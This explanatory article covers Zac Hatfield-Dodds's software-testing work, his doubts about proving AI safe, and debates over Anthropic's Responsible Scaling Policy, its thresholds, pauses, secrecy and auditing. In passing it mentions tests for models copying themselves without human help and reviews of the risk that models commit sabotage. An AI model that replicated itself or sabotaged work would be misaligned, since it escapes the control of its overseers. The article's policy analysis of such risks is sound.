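# Zac Hatfield-Dodds on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

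## Who is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, and what did he work on before the scaling policy?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds is an Australian software-testing specialist who works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Programmers know him mainly for Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python code for bugs. He is also one of the few Anthropic employees who argue in public about the company's safety rules, mostly in comment threads and with a notice that the views are his own.

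The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) is Anthropic's published framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. The first version dates from September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body with no financial interest in Anthropic that can appoint a majority of the company's board, though critics dispute how much power that gives it in practice.

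Most of the arguments take place on LessWrong, an online forum that Hatfield-Dodds describes as "famously obsessed with the trainable skills and social practice of rationality". Its other main subject is advanced AI, and many AI safety researchers publish their arguments there and criticise one another's. He has asked readers to take care when describing his statements, because "loose paraphrases etc have been a problem for me before".

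Hatfield-Dodds got into software testing when a program he wrote as a student at the Australian National University crashed. The program counted the trees in a research forest from a 3D model of many gigabytes. He told *PyDev of the Week* that it ran for about 16 hours on the full data and then crashed instead of saving its results. He spent a day learning Hypothesis, a testing library started by David MacIver, and then took about 20 seconds to find that another library his program used crashed whenever a column name contained a space. He stayed on to fix other bugs in Hypothesis, and six years later he was leading the project.

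According to Hatfield-Dodds's 2019 speaker biography on pretalx, he was at the university's 3A Institute, which was trying to build a new applied science to "manage the machines", meaning AI and other new technologies. By then he also helped maintain pytest, a tool that finds and runs Python tests. In 2021 he was still in Canberra, according to EuroPython, running a start-up called HypoFuzz alongside his doctorate. By November of that year he had joined Anthropic, and he wrote on LessWrong that he had been "halfway through a PhD on software testing and verification" before joining.

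By November 2023 he was leading Anthropic's assurance team, according to Software Engineering Radio. Later biographies omit that title. PyCon described him as a "member of technical staff" in 2025, and his LessWrong profile used nearly the same words in September 2026. That title could also apply to a team leader, so it is unclear whether he still leads the team. He was still at the company in May 2026, when PyCon US's *The Future of AI with Python* listed him under Anthropic as co-chair of the conference's AI track. His PhD is still under way.

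### Property-based testing

In an ordinary software test, the programmer picks one input, works out the right answer, and has the computer check that the code produces it. As Hatfield-Dodds explained to Software Engineering Radio, a programmer who overlooked an odd case while writing the code will probably overlook it again while writing the tests. In property-based testing, the programmer instead states a rule that must hold for every valid input, describes which inputs are valid, and has the computer search for one that breaks the rule.

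Suppose a function should sort a list of whole numbers, but a mistake makes it drop repeats. The property is that the output must contain exactly the numbers that went in, in ascending order. The tester specifies that any list of whole numbers is valid input, and Hypothesis generates lists and runs the function on each one. The empty list, [7] and [4, −2, 31] all pass. Then the function turns [12, 5, 12, −40] into [−40, 5, 12], and the test fails because one 12 is missing.

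Hypothesis now simplifies the input for as long as it still fails. The lists [12, 5, 12] and [12, 12] still fail, but [12] passes, so both copies have to stay. The numbers can also shrink, and the search ends at [0, 0]. The programmer sees this final list, which points to the duplicates as the cause.

Much depends on the choice of property. If the rule had required only ascending order, the faulty function would have passed every time. Even with a good rule, a pass is weak evidence, because it means only that none of the inputs Hypothesis tried, a hundred by default, made the test fail. The abstract of his 2024 tutorial for SciPy compares the method to Karl Popper's account of science, in which observations can refute a theory but never prove it, and adds that if the attempt at refutation fails, "your code is (probably) OK". He advises beginners to start with crude checks, such as whether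 saved data comes back unchanged when loaded, or whether valid input ever crashes the program.

### The 2025 bug-finding study

Many programmers struggle to think of properties to test. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Hatfield-Dodds, Muhammad Maaz, Liam DeVoe and Nicholas Carlini used a language model for this step. Their agent is a long written instruction to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It reads a piece of code and its documentation, proposes properties that the documentation or the code's actual use supports, then writes and runs Hypothesis tests for them. When a test fails, the agent judges whether the code or the test is at fault, and it files a bug report only if it concludes that the code is wrong.

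The team ran the agent on 100 Python packages, using the August 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1. They chose 15 packages from Python's standard library and 15 well-known outside packages, and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent went through 933 modules and produced 984 bug reports for $5,474, or $5.56 a report.

Two authors checked 50 of the 984 reports by hand and judged 56% to be valid bugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 70%. They judged 32% both valid and worth reporting to a maintainer. Before discussing their differences, the two had agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 50 came from the top 80% of reports, after Claude had graded them all to weed out clear false alarms, so the valid share of all 984 is probably lower. It would be about 45% if the bottom fifth held no real bugs. Top-ranked reports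 were valid much more often. Of the 21 that earned full marks under a revised scoring guide, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account for Anthropic by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, lists NumPy, SciPy and Pandas among the packages where they found bugs. The best-documented case is a NumPy function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which can produce only positive values. The agent tested for this and got negative numbers. The function was subtracting nearly equal quantities, so rounding error swamped the result. The agent proposed a wrong repair, so the human authors traced the cause and wrote a better formula. NumPy released their fix in version 2.3.4, according to Hypothesis.

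The authors chose five bugs to report to maintainers, who merged three patches and had yet to decide on a fourth when the authors wrote. The fifth report was a false alarm. The test ran correctly, but the property it checked was wrong because the agent had assumed that a function for computing Easter must always return a Sunday. The maintainers replied that it need not under the Julian calendar option.

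### His doubts about proofs of safety

Some researchers hope to secure advanced AI by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Unlike testing, such a proof covers every possible input. Hatfield-Dodds has argued against this approach since at least November 2021, when he joined a LessWrong thread about the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he saw "so many independently fatal objections" that he did not know how to organise them, so he offered $1,000 for solving what he called "a far easier problem".

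The problem concerns EfficientNet, a standard design for image-recognition networks, applied to the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set with at least 99% accuracy. Entrants could train a network or set its weights by hand. They then had to find the largest change in the probability it gives to a digit when the least significant bit of one pixel changes, making that pixel one step lighter or darker on a scale of 256. They had to prove their answer before 2023, without running the network or doing anything equivalent. He also offered to bet that nobody would manage it by 2025, and that even by 2040 nobody would have a "loosely equivalent proof" for a model in the class of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

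One of his reasons was the scale of large networks, which do enormous amounts of rounded arithmetic. He expected any provable limits on GPT-3's output to run from minus infinity to infinity, which would rule nothing out. His other reason, which no amount of computing power would remove, was that "a theorem is about the inside of your proof system". For instance, a proof about software assumes that the hardware works, but the Rowhammer attack corrupts memory through physical interference that the proof leaves out. People are also outside the proof system, and a theorem about safety would somehow have to pick them out from "a huge collection of atoms".

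A commenter, Maxwell, found a neat way around the prize problem. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the network's first layer could multiply each one by the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold. Anything in the darker half would round down to exactly zero, and later constants would turn everything else into exactly one, leaving only black and white. The cut falls between the original pixel values 127 and 128, which in binary are 01111111 and 10000000. Changing the last bit turns 127 into 126 and 128 into 129, so it never moves a pixel across the cut, and the largest possible change in probability is zero.

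Hatfield-Dodds said he would happily pay if it worked, though he found it "pretty strongly disanalogous to any kind of safety proof we care about". He was right, since the trick works by making the network insensitive to the change. But the trick also illustrates another commenter's more serious objection, that people would design AI systems to make proofs about them easy. Hatfield-Dodds apologised to that commenter for seeming to attack a strawman and narrowed his claim. He wrote that being able to state theorems about human-level AI was "absolutely necessary for success", but not close to sufficient. Maxwell promised to build the network when he had time, but the thread contains no finished entry or payout.

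Three years later Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made the case again in a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which he opened with "I am not against formal verification. I quite like it." His targets included *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper he had declined to co-author. It calls for a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a program that proves an AI system meets the specification within that model. He objected that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world.

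He mentioned a related proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, and said that doing so would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The best answer came in early 2025 from Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both proposals. He agreed that proofs about the insides of today's large networks are unlikely to be practical. He would let the network compute anything, but put a simple gatekeeper between it and the world that allows an action only if it comes with a proof. For DNA, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else.

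This fully answers the objection about weights. It only partly answers the other objection, because the hard judgement is now left to the board, although a list of sequences is much easier to trust than a model of the human body. It also helps only where the danger has to pass through a gate that somebody can specify.

Since then AI has become much better at writing proofs. Tegmark (2025), in a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, reported that success rates for automatic code verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These proofs are about ordinary programs, a use of AI that Hatfield-Dodds had said he was "broadly a fan of", so they don't settle his 2040 bet. They do weaken whatever part of his case rests on the limits of proof tools, although better tools still can't establish whether a specification is the right one.

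Hatfield-Dodds has a second bet that will be settled sooner. In August 2024, in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post *Provably Safe AI*, he staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. At those odds, he needs to be about 91% sure of winning to break even. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has made at least three physical copies of a mechanical lock that comes with a formal proof that it can't be picked. If such a lock exists by then, expert attempts to pick it during 2027 will decide the bet.

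### "Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI"

Hatfield-Dodds explained why he kept working at a company building AI, despite doubting that proofs would make it safe, in *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, which he posted on LessWrong on 14 January 2023. He stressed that the essay gave only his own views. He also explained there why he had left his PhD unfinished and moved to San Francisco: "if it wasn't for x-risk I wouldn't be in AI at all". X-risk is the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.

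The essay's main claim is that "high confidence in doom is unjustified", where doom means that AI strips all humans of power before the end of the century. He argued that nobody yet knew whether making AI safe was as hard as developing the steam engine, as hard as fusion power, or harder. Practical safety work on general-purpose systems had become possible only a few years earlier, and in only a few laboratories. The work he had seen, on training models to be helpful and harmless and on understanding what happens inside them, was going better than he expected.

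He also rejected the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations while its good behaviour will not. In his experience the two had carried over about equally well.

Hatfield-Dodds conceded some points to readers who disagreed. When one cited research he had co-written, he agreed that models were "on net exhibiting more concerning behavior as they scale up". Another asked which truths he had left out for the sake of hope. He replied that he found a 95% chance of human extinction in his lifetime credible, and put the chance of having good enough tools for inspecting models in time at between 0 and 40%. He wrote that hope was an attitude to the facts and "not a claim about the facts". The essay is much less cheerful than its title. Because he was arguing against certainty, a reader could agree with all of it and still expect the worst.

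Two of his reasons are directly relevant to the policy Anthropic published eight months later. He thought developers could test a model repeatedly during training, since its results are fairly predictable from its size, and "just stop training unless you have a strong positive case for safety!" He also expected that if one major laboratory saw something that really scared it, "other labs would in fact agree to a moratorium" while they investigated. That second expectation is in some tension with the 2026 rewrite of the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification for the rewrite was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and its competitors did not.

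## How has he explained the policy's tests, compute thresholds and pauses?

On 19 September 2023 Hatfield-Dodds (2023) announced the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. He opened with a short note of his own, which began "I'm delighted that Anthropic has formally committed to our responsible scaling policy", and most of the rest was the company's announcement. He gave his own explanations in the comments, where readers asked how the rules would work.

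It isn't public how much of the policy is his work. He wrote "we" and "our" when discussing it, and told one questioner he had "personally spent more time thinking about the autonomous replication than the biorisk evals". Evals are tests of what a model can do. The remark suggests he knew the replication tests well, but he didn't say he had designed or run any of them. Anthropic (2023) wrote in the policy that it had developed the replication tests in consultation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, an outside group that specialised in such tests.

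### The safety levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level sets the safeguards required for a given degree of dangerous capability. A chess program or a language model from 2018 is ASL-1 and needs no safeguards. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about bioweapons that no search engine would turn up, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, in ASL-2.

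Under version 1, a model could reach ASL-3 by substantially raising the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic took a catastrophe to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. In both cases, the company would count anything the model could do after further work costing less than 1% of what its training cost, because a thief could probably remove the safety training for that much.

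Reaching ASL-3 would trigger safeguards at two points. Before training any further, Anthropic had to define ASL-4 and secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The security had to be strong enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal the weights and states could not steal them cheaply. Before anyone used the model, world-class experts had to spend many dozens of hours on each type of danger, trying and failing to get seriously harmful help from it.

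A reader in the announcement thread asked how experts could attack a model that wasn't yet allowed to produce any output. The objection was valid, because the rule covered use inside the company as well as outside. Version 2, from October 2024, fixed the problem by allowing safety testing under access controls and monitoring.

Another reader objected to the 50% definition because it would count a model as safe if it could replicate but scored badly because testers had failed to bring out the ability. Version 2 went further than this reader had asked. Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more tests and faster preparation but no longer require ASL-3 safeguards, because the company no longer thought abilities at that level called for them. These were the tests Hatfield-Dodds had thought about most, but he has no known comment on the change.

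He is also not known to have commented on version 2.2, which Anthropic put into effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before releasing its first ASL-3 model. That version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders with access to systems that handle the model weights.

### Four times, three months, six times

A developer can't easily stop training at the moment a model becomes dangerous. Serious tests take time, and the model may go on improving while they run. Anthropic therefore wanted its tests to trigger early, and it measured how early in effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed if nobody had improved the training methods. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed for a given result, a model trained with it has twice as much effective compute as the computation actually used.

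Version 1 had a 6x safety buffer, so if a model would become dangerous at effective compute D, the test should trigger at D/6. Anthropic would test after every 4x rise in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run. In the worst case, a model is tested just below D/6 and doesn't trigger the test. By the next test it has grown to 4 × D/6, or two-thirds of D, which does trigger it. The model would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach D.

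Anthropic would also test every three months, regardless of compute, to catch improvements that people make to a model after its main training, such as better fine-tuning or better tools.

The time this allowed depends on how fast models improve. In version 2.1, Anthropic estimated that the world's leading models had gained about 35x a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied 4.2x from more computation, 2.8x from better algorithms and, by an informal guess, 3x from work done after the main training. At that rate, a 4x rise takes about 4.7 months, and the last 1.5x takes about six weeks. The three-month test would usually come first. By then, a model that had just missed the trigger would have grown 2.4x, leaving a margin of about 2.5x.

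The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on knowing where D is. Setting a 6x buffer requires working out how much more training separates a given test score from a kind of danger that no model has yet posed. Version 1 said only that Anthropic had "aimed" for 6x. A year later Anthropic dropped the number, writing that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Outsiders couldn't check the 4x intervals either, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute. Hatfield-Dodds supports keeping that information secret.

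Version 2 kept the 4x interval but doubled the three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of quality. Version 2 also measured the 4x before any later fine-tuning. Without the 3x for fine-tuning, growth is about 11.8x a year and a 4x rise takes nearly seven months, so the six-month limit comes first. In those six months, a model's total growth, including fine-tuning, would be about 5.9x, almost the whole of the old buffer. A model that had narrowly missed the trigger under version 1 could be close to the level of concern by its next scheduled test.

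The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called six months "fine for now". Its author expected to be less comfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, and would then prefer tests on the finished model before each release. The author acknowledged that this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests.

Version 2 replaced the fixed buffer by reversing the burden of proof. Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each danger threshold, including a forecast of how much the model might improve before the next test. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This is closer than version 1 to the "strong positive case for safety" that Hatfield-Dodds had asked for in his January 2023 essay. But such a case is easier to dispute than a test score, and Anthropic's chief executive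 and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide whether it was good enough.

Hatfield-Dodds doesn't appear to have commented on version 2 when it came out. His known verdict on it is from 2026, after it had been replaced, when he wrote that "following it would not actually lead to good outcomes". Version 3 has another schedule, based on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months, according to the article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*.

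### What if a released model turns out to be dangerous?

Someone in the 2023 thread asked what would happen if Anthropic released a model as ASL-2, then discovered months later that it was more dangerous than that and had no known fix. By then, businesses would have built critical systems on it.

Hatfield-Dodds answered that Anthropic would "try really hard to avoid this situation", partly because "de-deployment would suck". He thought the situation unlikely and quoted the rule for it. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing customers' uses for serious risks. If it found an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving those customers. Anthropic didn't promise to withdraw the model, and it expected the buffer to make withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

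The reader asked why he thought it unlikely. He replied that Anthropic had "deliberately set conservative thresholds". He didn't expect the first models that passed the ASL-3 tests to be seriously dangerous "without improved fine-tuning or agent-scaffolding" (scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks), and the company would test again every three months to check this. He also believed that Anthropic could control many of the risks in such a model after release, for example by retraining it or adding filters that block harmful requests and answers. He added that he knew the replication tests better than the biological ones, and that the answer "might vary by domain".

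This answer is reasonable for a model that runs only on computers Anthropic or its partners control, because they can add a filter at any time. But it depends on how conservative the thresholds really are, which is the same unmeasured quantity as the 6x. The regular re-test he relied on also became half as frequent a year later. Version 2 of the policy was firmer than he had been on the question itself. If quicker protections proved inadequate, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one until the full safeguards were ready.

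Another LessWrong user later worried that open-source projects would copy Anthropic's policy without noticing that filters don't help once other people have the model's weights. Hatfield-Dodds replied, apparently in May 2024, that meeting even the ASL-2 commitments was "presently beyond the state of the art" once anyone could download the weights. If a project managed to keep RSP-like commitments while releasing its weights, he thought "that would be pretty cool". The other user answered that some people would miss the point unless the policy spelled it out. That seems right about the drafting, since readers of version 1 have to infer the point from safeguards that only the model's operator can enforce.

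### Vaniver's critique

In October 2023, Vaniver made a more general criticism in *Vaniver’s thoughts on Anthropic’s RSP*. Vaniver considered the policy much better than scaling without one, and particularly praised Anthropic's promises to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause and to make one person responsible for ensuring it kept its commitments.

Vaniver's main objection was that testing "can only prove the presence of capabilities, not their absence". Hatfield-Dodds says much the same about software testing. This is tolerable for a sorting function, because someone can fix a missed bug later. But Vaniver feared that a dangerous ability might appear suddenly between tests, and wasn't convinced that 4x steps were small enough to prevent it.

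Another problem was that Anthropic would train a model under ASL-2 security and discover only afterwards that it needed ASL-3 security. By then a thief might already have broken in, and other thieves who heard about an unexplained pause would infer that there was something worth stealing.

Hatfield-Dodds isn't known to have replied. The defence came from a commenter who wrote about Anthropic as an outsider would. The commenter pointed to the safety buffer, arguing that if the tests trigger well before the danger, the company has time to improve its security. The commenter also called abilities that appear suddenly an engineering problem, because testers can always make the tests more sensitive.

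Vaniver agreed that buffers helped but still thought it safer for a lab to have ASL-3 security in place before a model reached the ASL-3 threshold. Version 1 of the policy didn't specify whether Anthropic's researchers should go ahead if they saw a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase in compute would produce an ASL-3 model. I doubt that more sensitive tests would settle this, because they also produce more false alarms, and somebody then has to decide which alarms are false.

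In version 2.1, Anthropic later moved the policy partly towards Vaniver's position in two ways. It allowed its Responsible Scaling Officer to set a smaller step than 4x for a model just below a threshold. It also changed the baseline for misuse. Version 1 compared a model with whatever people could currently find elsewhere, so a model might become acceptable simply because dangerous information had spread. Vaniver had proposed a fixed baseline, such as what search engines offered in 2021, and Anthropic chose the online resources of 2023.

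### Did version 1 require a pause?

According to the announcement Hatfield-Dodds posted, the safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to temporarily stop training stronger models if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic put this commitment in bold type in the policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls it perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a later review under Hatfield-Dodds's post. He accepted that the sentence about pausing "might be technically true" but thought it had misled people into expecting Anthropic to stop until its models were safe. The company could revise the policy, he wrote, so "pausing is only required until the policy is changed", and it had made no commitments for ASL-4, the level at which he thought AI might begin to threaten human survival. He also called the ASL-3 protections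 vague and said there was no independent analysis of whether they were enough. He still thought Anthropic's policies and governance were clearly better than its competitors'. He thought carrying on might even be the right choice for a relatively responsible company, but that Anthropic should say so.

On a plain reading, version 1 did require a pause while it was in force. The sentence in bold is somewhat flexible, since it commits Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models, but the detailed procedure is stricter. If a test triggered and the next level's security wasn't ready, training had to stop. If Anthropic then concluded that the model was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put the security in place.

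The company could also conclude that the test had been too cautious, then write new tests and carry on once its board had approved the change. Critics on LessWrong pointed out that the policy didn't say who would do this analysis, and that the company would lose a great deal of money by deciding that the danger was real. Others argued that Anthropic was confident of having the listed security measures ready in time, so the promise to pause would never require it to give anything up, though Anthropic itself expected "difficult, binding constraints".

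The pause still applied without a definition of ASL-4, because Anthropic had promised to write one before training beyond the ASL-3 trigger. But the company could decide later how demanding ASL-4 would be. In the announcement, Anthropic promised to write the ASL-4 safety measures before reaching ASL-3, while in the policy it committed only to defining the dangerous capabilities and the tests for them.

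That difference mattered in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped the general promise to define each level before reaching the one below, saying that dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat groups. When a critic complained after the release of Claude Opus 4 that ASL-4 still had no public definition, Hubinger, another Anthropic employee who comments in a personal capacity, replied "This is false" and pointed to the thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. He was right about the thresholds, but the March text had left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update", so anyone who had relied on the wording of the 2023 announcement had reason to feel they had been promised more.

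Greenblatt's point about revision has held up best. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) stressed the value of committing to safety standards before models reach critical capabilities, to avoid motivated reasoning later. A company that can rewrite its standards gets less of that protection. Version 1 did put some limits on changes. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish it before acting on it. Anthropic expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

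By version 2.1 the exception was much wider. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if any other leading developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Version 3 went further and, as GovAI describes, turned some unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

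Hatfield-Dodds is not known to have replied to Greenblatt's review. The closest he came was his 2026 defence of version 3, where he wrote that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". That is true, and it answers people who accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's earlier claim that the company could escape the pause without breaking any.

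In a related dispute in March 2024, critics said that by releasing Claude 3, Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. There is no known comment from Hatfield-Dodds on that promise.

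## Why does he defend Anthropic's confidentiality, and what do critics answer?

In mid-2024, Hatfield-Dodds gave his fullest account of what he can and can't say. He was replying to a list of requests for Anthropic from Zach Stein-Perlman, a LessWrong writer who tracks how AI companies handle safety. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic was the best of the leading developers on safety, and addressed his requests to it because it was the most likely to listen. He sent the list to Hatfield-Dodds privately and posted a slightly longer version two weeks later.

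He wanted Anthropic to let outside auditors such as METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, examine its models before release and publish what they found. He also wanted stronger or clearer ASL-3 safeguards, ideally with security good enough to stop most attacks by the most capable states, though he considered that unrealistic. He thought Anthropic should probably encourage staff to discuss AI risk and the company's conduct in public, as long as they kept its secrets and made clear they weren't speaking for it. He passed on a request from most of his peers that Anthropic publish each model's size and training compute, but was undecided about it himself.

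### His reply

Hatfield-Dodds first addressed the idea of staff speaking openly. He already felt free to talk on those terms, and did so with friends, at public events and sometimes online. But he wrote that avoiding misleading statements while keeping confidences "takes way more effort than you might think". He routinely ran comments past several colleagues before posting and often redrafted them, as he had with this reply.

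He guessed that most of his colleagues kept quiet because public writing was "absolutely exhausting" and anyone who misremembered something was "treated as a liar". He blamed "a loud minority" for making the AI safety community the most hostile place he spent time in. To show what the confidentiality constraint was like, he asked readers to imagine a long conversation about AI risk in which they couldn't reveal anything about LessWrong or anything they had learned there. They would need an independent public source for every claim and would have to avoid jargon that hinted at the site.

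He said less about safety culture inside Anthropic, but he mentioned running introductory courses for employees on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). The courses kept public and confidential material clearly apart so that staff could discuss the public part with anyone. This is a good sign that staff could learn and talk about the risks, though it isn't much evidence of how Anthropic handles safety when it conflicts with a product launch.

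He then turned to the other requests, many of which he called "unimplementable". One was for safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic was hiring specialists, he wrote, but the field was less than a year old and had no best practice to adopt. There were no established auditors or audit standards either. He asked how a company should choose among dozens of would-be auditors, whether they could keep their special access to models secure, and who would decide what they could publish if they disagreed with the company about acceptable risk.

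Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he "strongly" supported Anthropic's nondisclosure about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, and that he had "never seen a compelling argument" that publishing such information would be good for safety overall. He would have liked the company to share more on some other subjects, but busy people would have to find time to do it.

He didn't address the drawback that outsiders can't check Anthropic's testing intervals without its compute figures. If an auditor could check the intervals privately, that would be a good reason not to publish the figures, but he had just said there were no auditors, so in 2024 nobody outside the company could check them.

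### Confidential by default

Later in the thread, Ben Pace, another LessWrong user, suggested that Anthropic's leaders had made the confidentiality rules strict partly to keep staff out of public debate. Hatfield-Dodds replied that he endorsed the rules and was confident that everyone who set them saw the difficulty of communicating as a drawback. But he said "the unilateralist's curse and entangled truths" made confidentiality by default "the only viable policy".

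When any member of a group can take an irreversible step alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 100 employees know a dangerous fact, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging it harmless and publishing it. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

"Entangled truths" means that people can work out one fact from another. If Anthropic announced that it had retested a model because its effective compute had risen fourfold, competitors would learn something about its training runs.

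These are good reasons to stop employees from releasing information on their own judgement, but they don't settle how much the company should release. If a central team makes the decision, the curse largely disappears, and the team can look for entangled facts more carefully than one person drafting a comment can.

### Is the plan the problem?

Adam Scholl, another critic, guessed instead that the stress arose because Anthropic's plan was "so hard to defend, due to making little sense". As he understood it, the company was building a mind vastly smarter than any human and relying on "periodic vibe checks" to see whether its staff felt worried.

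A commenter called this a straw man, while agreeing with the broader point. Scholl defended it, saying that testers can't observe most of the dangerous properties directly, so they look for distant signs of them. They might check whether a model can search a file system for passwords, as partial evidence that it could copy itself. People at Anthropic then decide what the result means, under a policy that Scholl thought had too many caveats to constrain them.

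He was right that the assessments involve judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". "Vibe check" is still an exaggeration, because test results limit what an honest assessor can conclude.

Scholl's explanation of the stress is less convincing. One commenter defended it by arguing that a responsible company would have reassuring details to offer, so failing to reassure people was strong evidence of bad behaviour. That would follow if a responsible company found public debate much easier than an irresponsible one, but confidentiality stops its staff from using many of those details. If a responsible company had an 80% chance of struggling this much and an irresponsible one had a 95% chance, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise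 the probability of irresponsibility only from 50% to about 54%.

Pace made the point more moderately, writing that people accused of stealing money have an easier time if they didn't do it, partly because they can show the books. Hatfield-Dodds can't disclose the equivalent evidence, whether or not it would support him.

Others took his side. One, who worked in policy, wrote that people without experience of strict confidentiality "probably radically underestimate" the friction it causes. Another thought the stress had almost nothing to do with how good Anthropic's case was.

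The thread contains less evidence for his complaint about being treated as a liar. When a reader asked for examples, one commenter cited the dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier, and said critics had misread the company. Another replied that a major investor and a well-known researcher had both reported that Anthropic's chief executive privately told them the company intended not to.

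Two and a half days after posting the list, Stein-Perlman added that it was fine but that publishing it had been "a poor use of everyone's attention". He had meant it mainly for Hatfield-Dodds, didn't want it to become bad publicity for Anthropic, and found that the replies left him "sad and distracted". He didn't withdraw the main requests. His experience somewhat supports what Hatfield-Dodds said about the community, since a friendly critic's suggestions had led within days to an argument about whether Anthropic had a plan at all.

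### What the company owes outsiders

Pace accepted that secrecy by default might be necessary, but thought it gave Anthropic more work to do. By his account, the company believed its own product carried a 10–25% chance of existential catastrophe. He argued that anyone with that much power over people who never agreed to it has a duty to be "auditable" and to answer their questions directly. He said staff had wanted to tell him more about the company's safety policies, as distinct from its trade secrets, but couldn't.

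He proposed regular public question sessions and teams assigned to find internal information that the company could publish. Some research teams would spend 10–50% of their year explaining the company's decisions. He wanted Anthropic to give its best answer the same day, instead of a blog post six months later.

Hatfield-Dodds doesn't answer this in his argument for secrecy. The weak part of Pace's criticism is his demand for speed, because people are most likely to accidentally reveal entangled facts when they answer quickly. Written answers on a fixed schedule would avoid much of that risk. Pace's suspicion about the leaders' motives was an inference from their conduct, and Hatfield-Dodds, who knows some of the people involved, rejected it. Apparently it was Hatfield-Dodds who then declined to continue out of respect for Stein-Perlman's wishes, adding that he was thinking of writing his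 own post. He isn't known to have published one.

Another commenter had repeatedly heard that some criticism of Anthropic "wouldn't seem so bad if you knew what was happening behind the scenes". The commenter accepted that this might be true, but had no way to check. Such assurances are poor evidence, because staff at a careless company could sincerely offer them too. Hatfield-Dodds hadn't gone that far, but he had dismissed calls to "do more X" because, he said, Anthropic had generally considered them and chosen the best available tradeoff. Readers couldn't examine that reasoning either. A second commenter said they had lost much of their faith in corporate governance because of this pattern and now looked to governments instead.

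### Are there auditors now?

In October 2024, Stein-Perlman again asked for strong outside auditing, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Hatfield-Dodds replied that he knew of nobody who could do it, and that it felt like "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition". He pointed out that Anthropic had promised to seek outside experts' feedback and to fund new evaluators.

Someone from METR disagreed, writing that METR was short of capacity but that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle. One of the less demanding options they suggested was to embed a METR employee in a company to observe its processes.

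Two years later Anthropic agreed to something very similar. This began when METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed another such report after seeing an unredacted copy. In May METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's first risk report under version 3 of the policy, and expected the company to revise the public text. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

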